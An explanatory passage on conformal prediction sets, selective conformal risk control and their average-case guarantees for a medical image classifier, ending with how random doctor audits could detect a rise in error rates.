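Prediction sets can also include a dangerous but less likely label, such as an aggressive cancer with a 20% probability when the top label is a benign tumour.

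But the guarantee is an average over all images, so like calibration it can fail for some groups, such as night photographs. More worryingly, it can fail for the images on which a system acts. Suppose half the images get a single label, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half get larger sets that always include the correct label. The overall rate is the guaranteed 90%, but a system that acts on the single labels is wrong 20% of the time.

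*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines prediction sets with deferral. One threshold determines which images to accept, and a second determines how many labels to include for those images. The method sets both thresholds to meet required levels of coverage and risk while keeping the sets small.

Conformal risk control, a related method, can limit the mistakes of the threshold rule itself. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes it as keeping the average of a chosen loss below a limit. The loss must have a maximum and change in only one direction as the threshold rises. Accepting a wrong label fits these conditions, since a higher threshold never adds such mistakes. With L = 50, keeping accepted mistakes to 0.2% of all images would keep the average loss from them to 0.1 per image. This takes at least 499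 labelled images, even if the classifier makes no accepted mistakes on them. The guarantee again covers only the average, so the error rate could still be high in some groups.

All these guarantees require new images to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Rudner and Toner object that this assumption fails in the situations where people most need a warning, and that the failure is often impossible to detect. The engineering paper adds that even a valid guarantee has limited use if the range of possible answers is too wide to inform a decision. For an image classifier, that would mean a set with so many labels that the doctor learns almost nothing.

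Random checks during use are a partial remedy. A hospital could have doctors label a small random sample of the images the system accepts, including those with very high confidence. If the error rate is supposed to be 2%, a sample of 150 should contain about three mistakes. Raising an alarm at seven or more mistakes would give a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch a rise in the error rate to 6% about 80% of the time. These checks would detect a general loss of accuracy without relying on the confidences, but they would not find a rare group of mistakes or stop a careful attacker.
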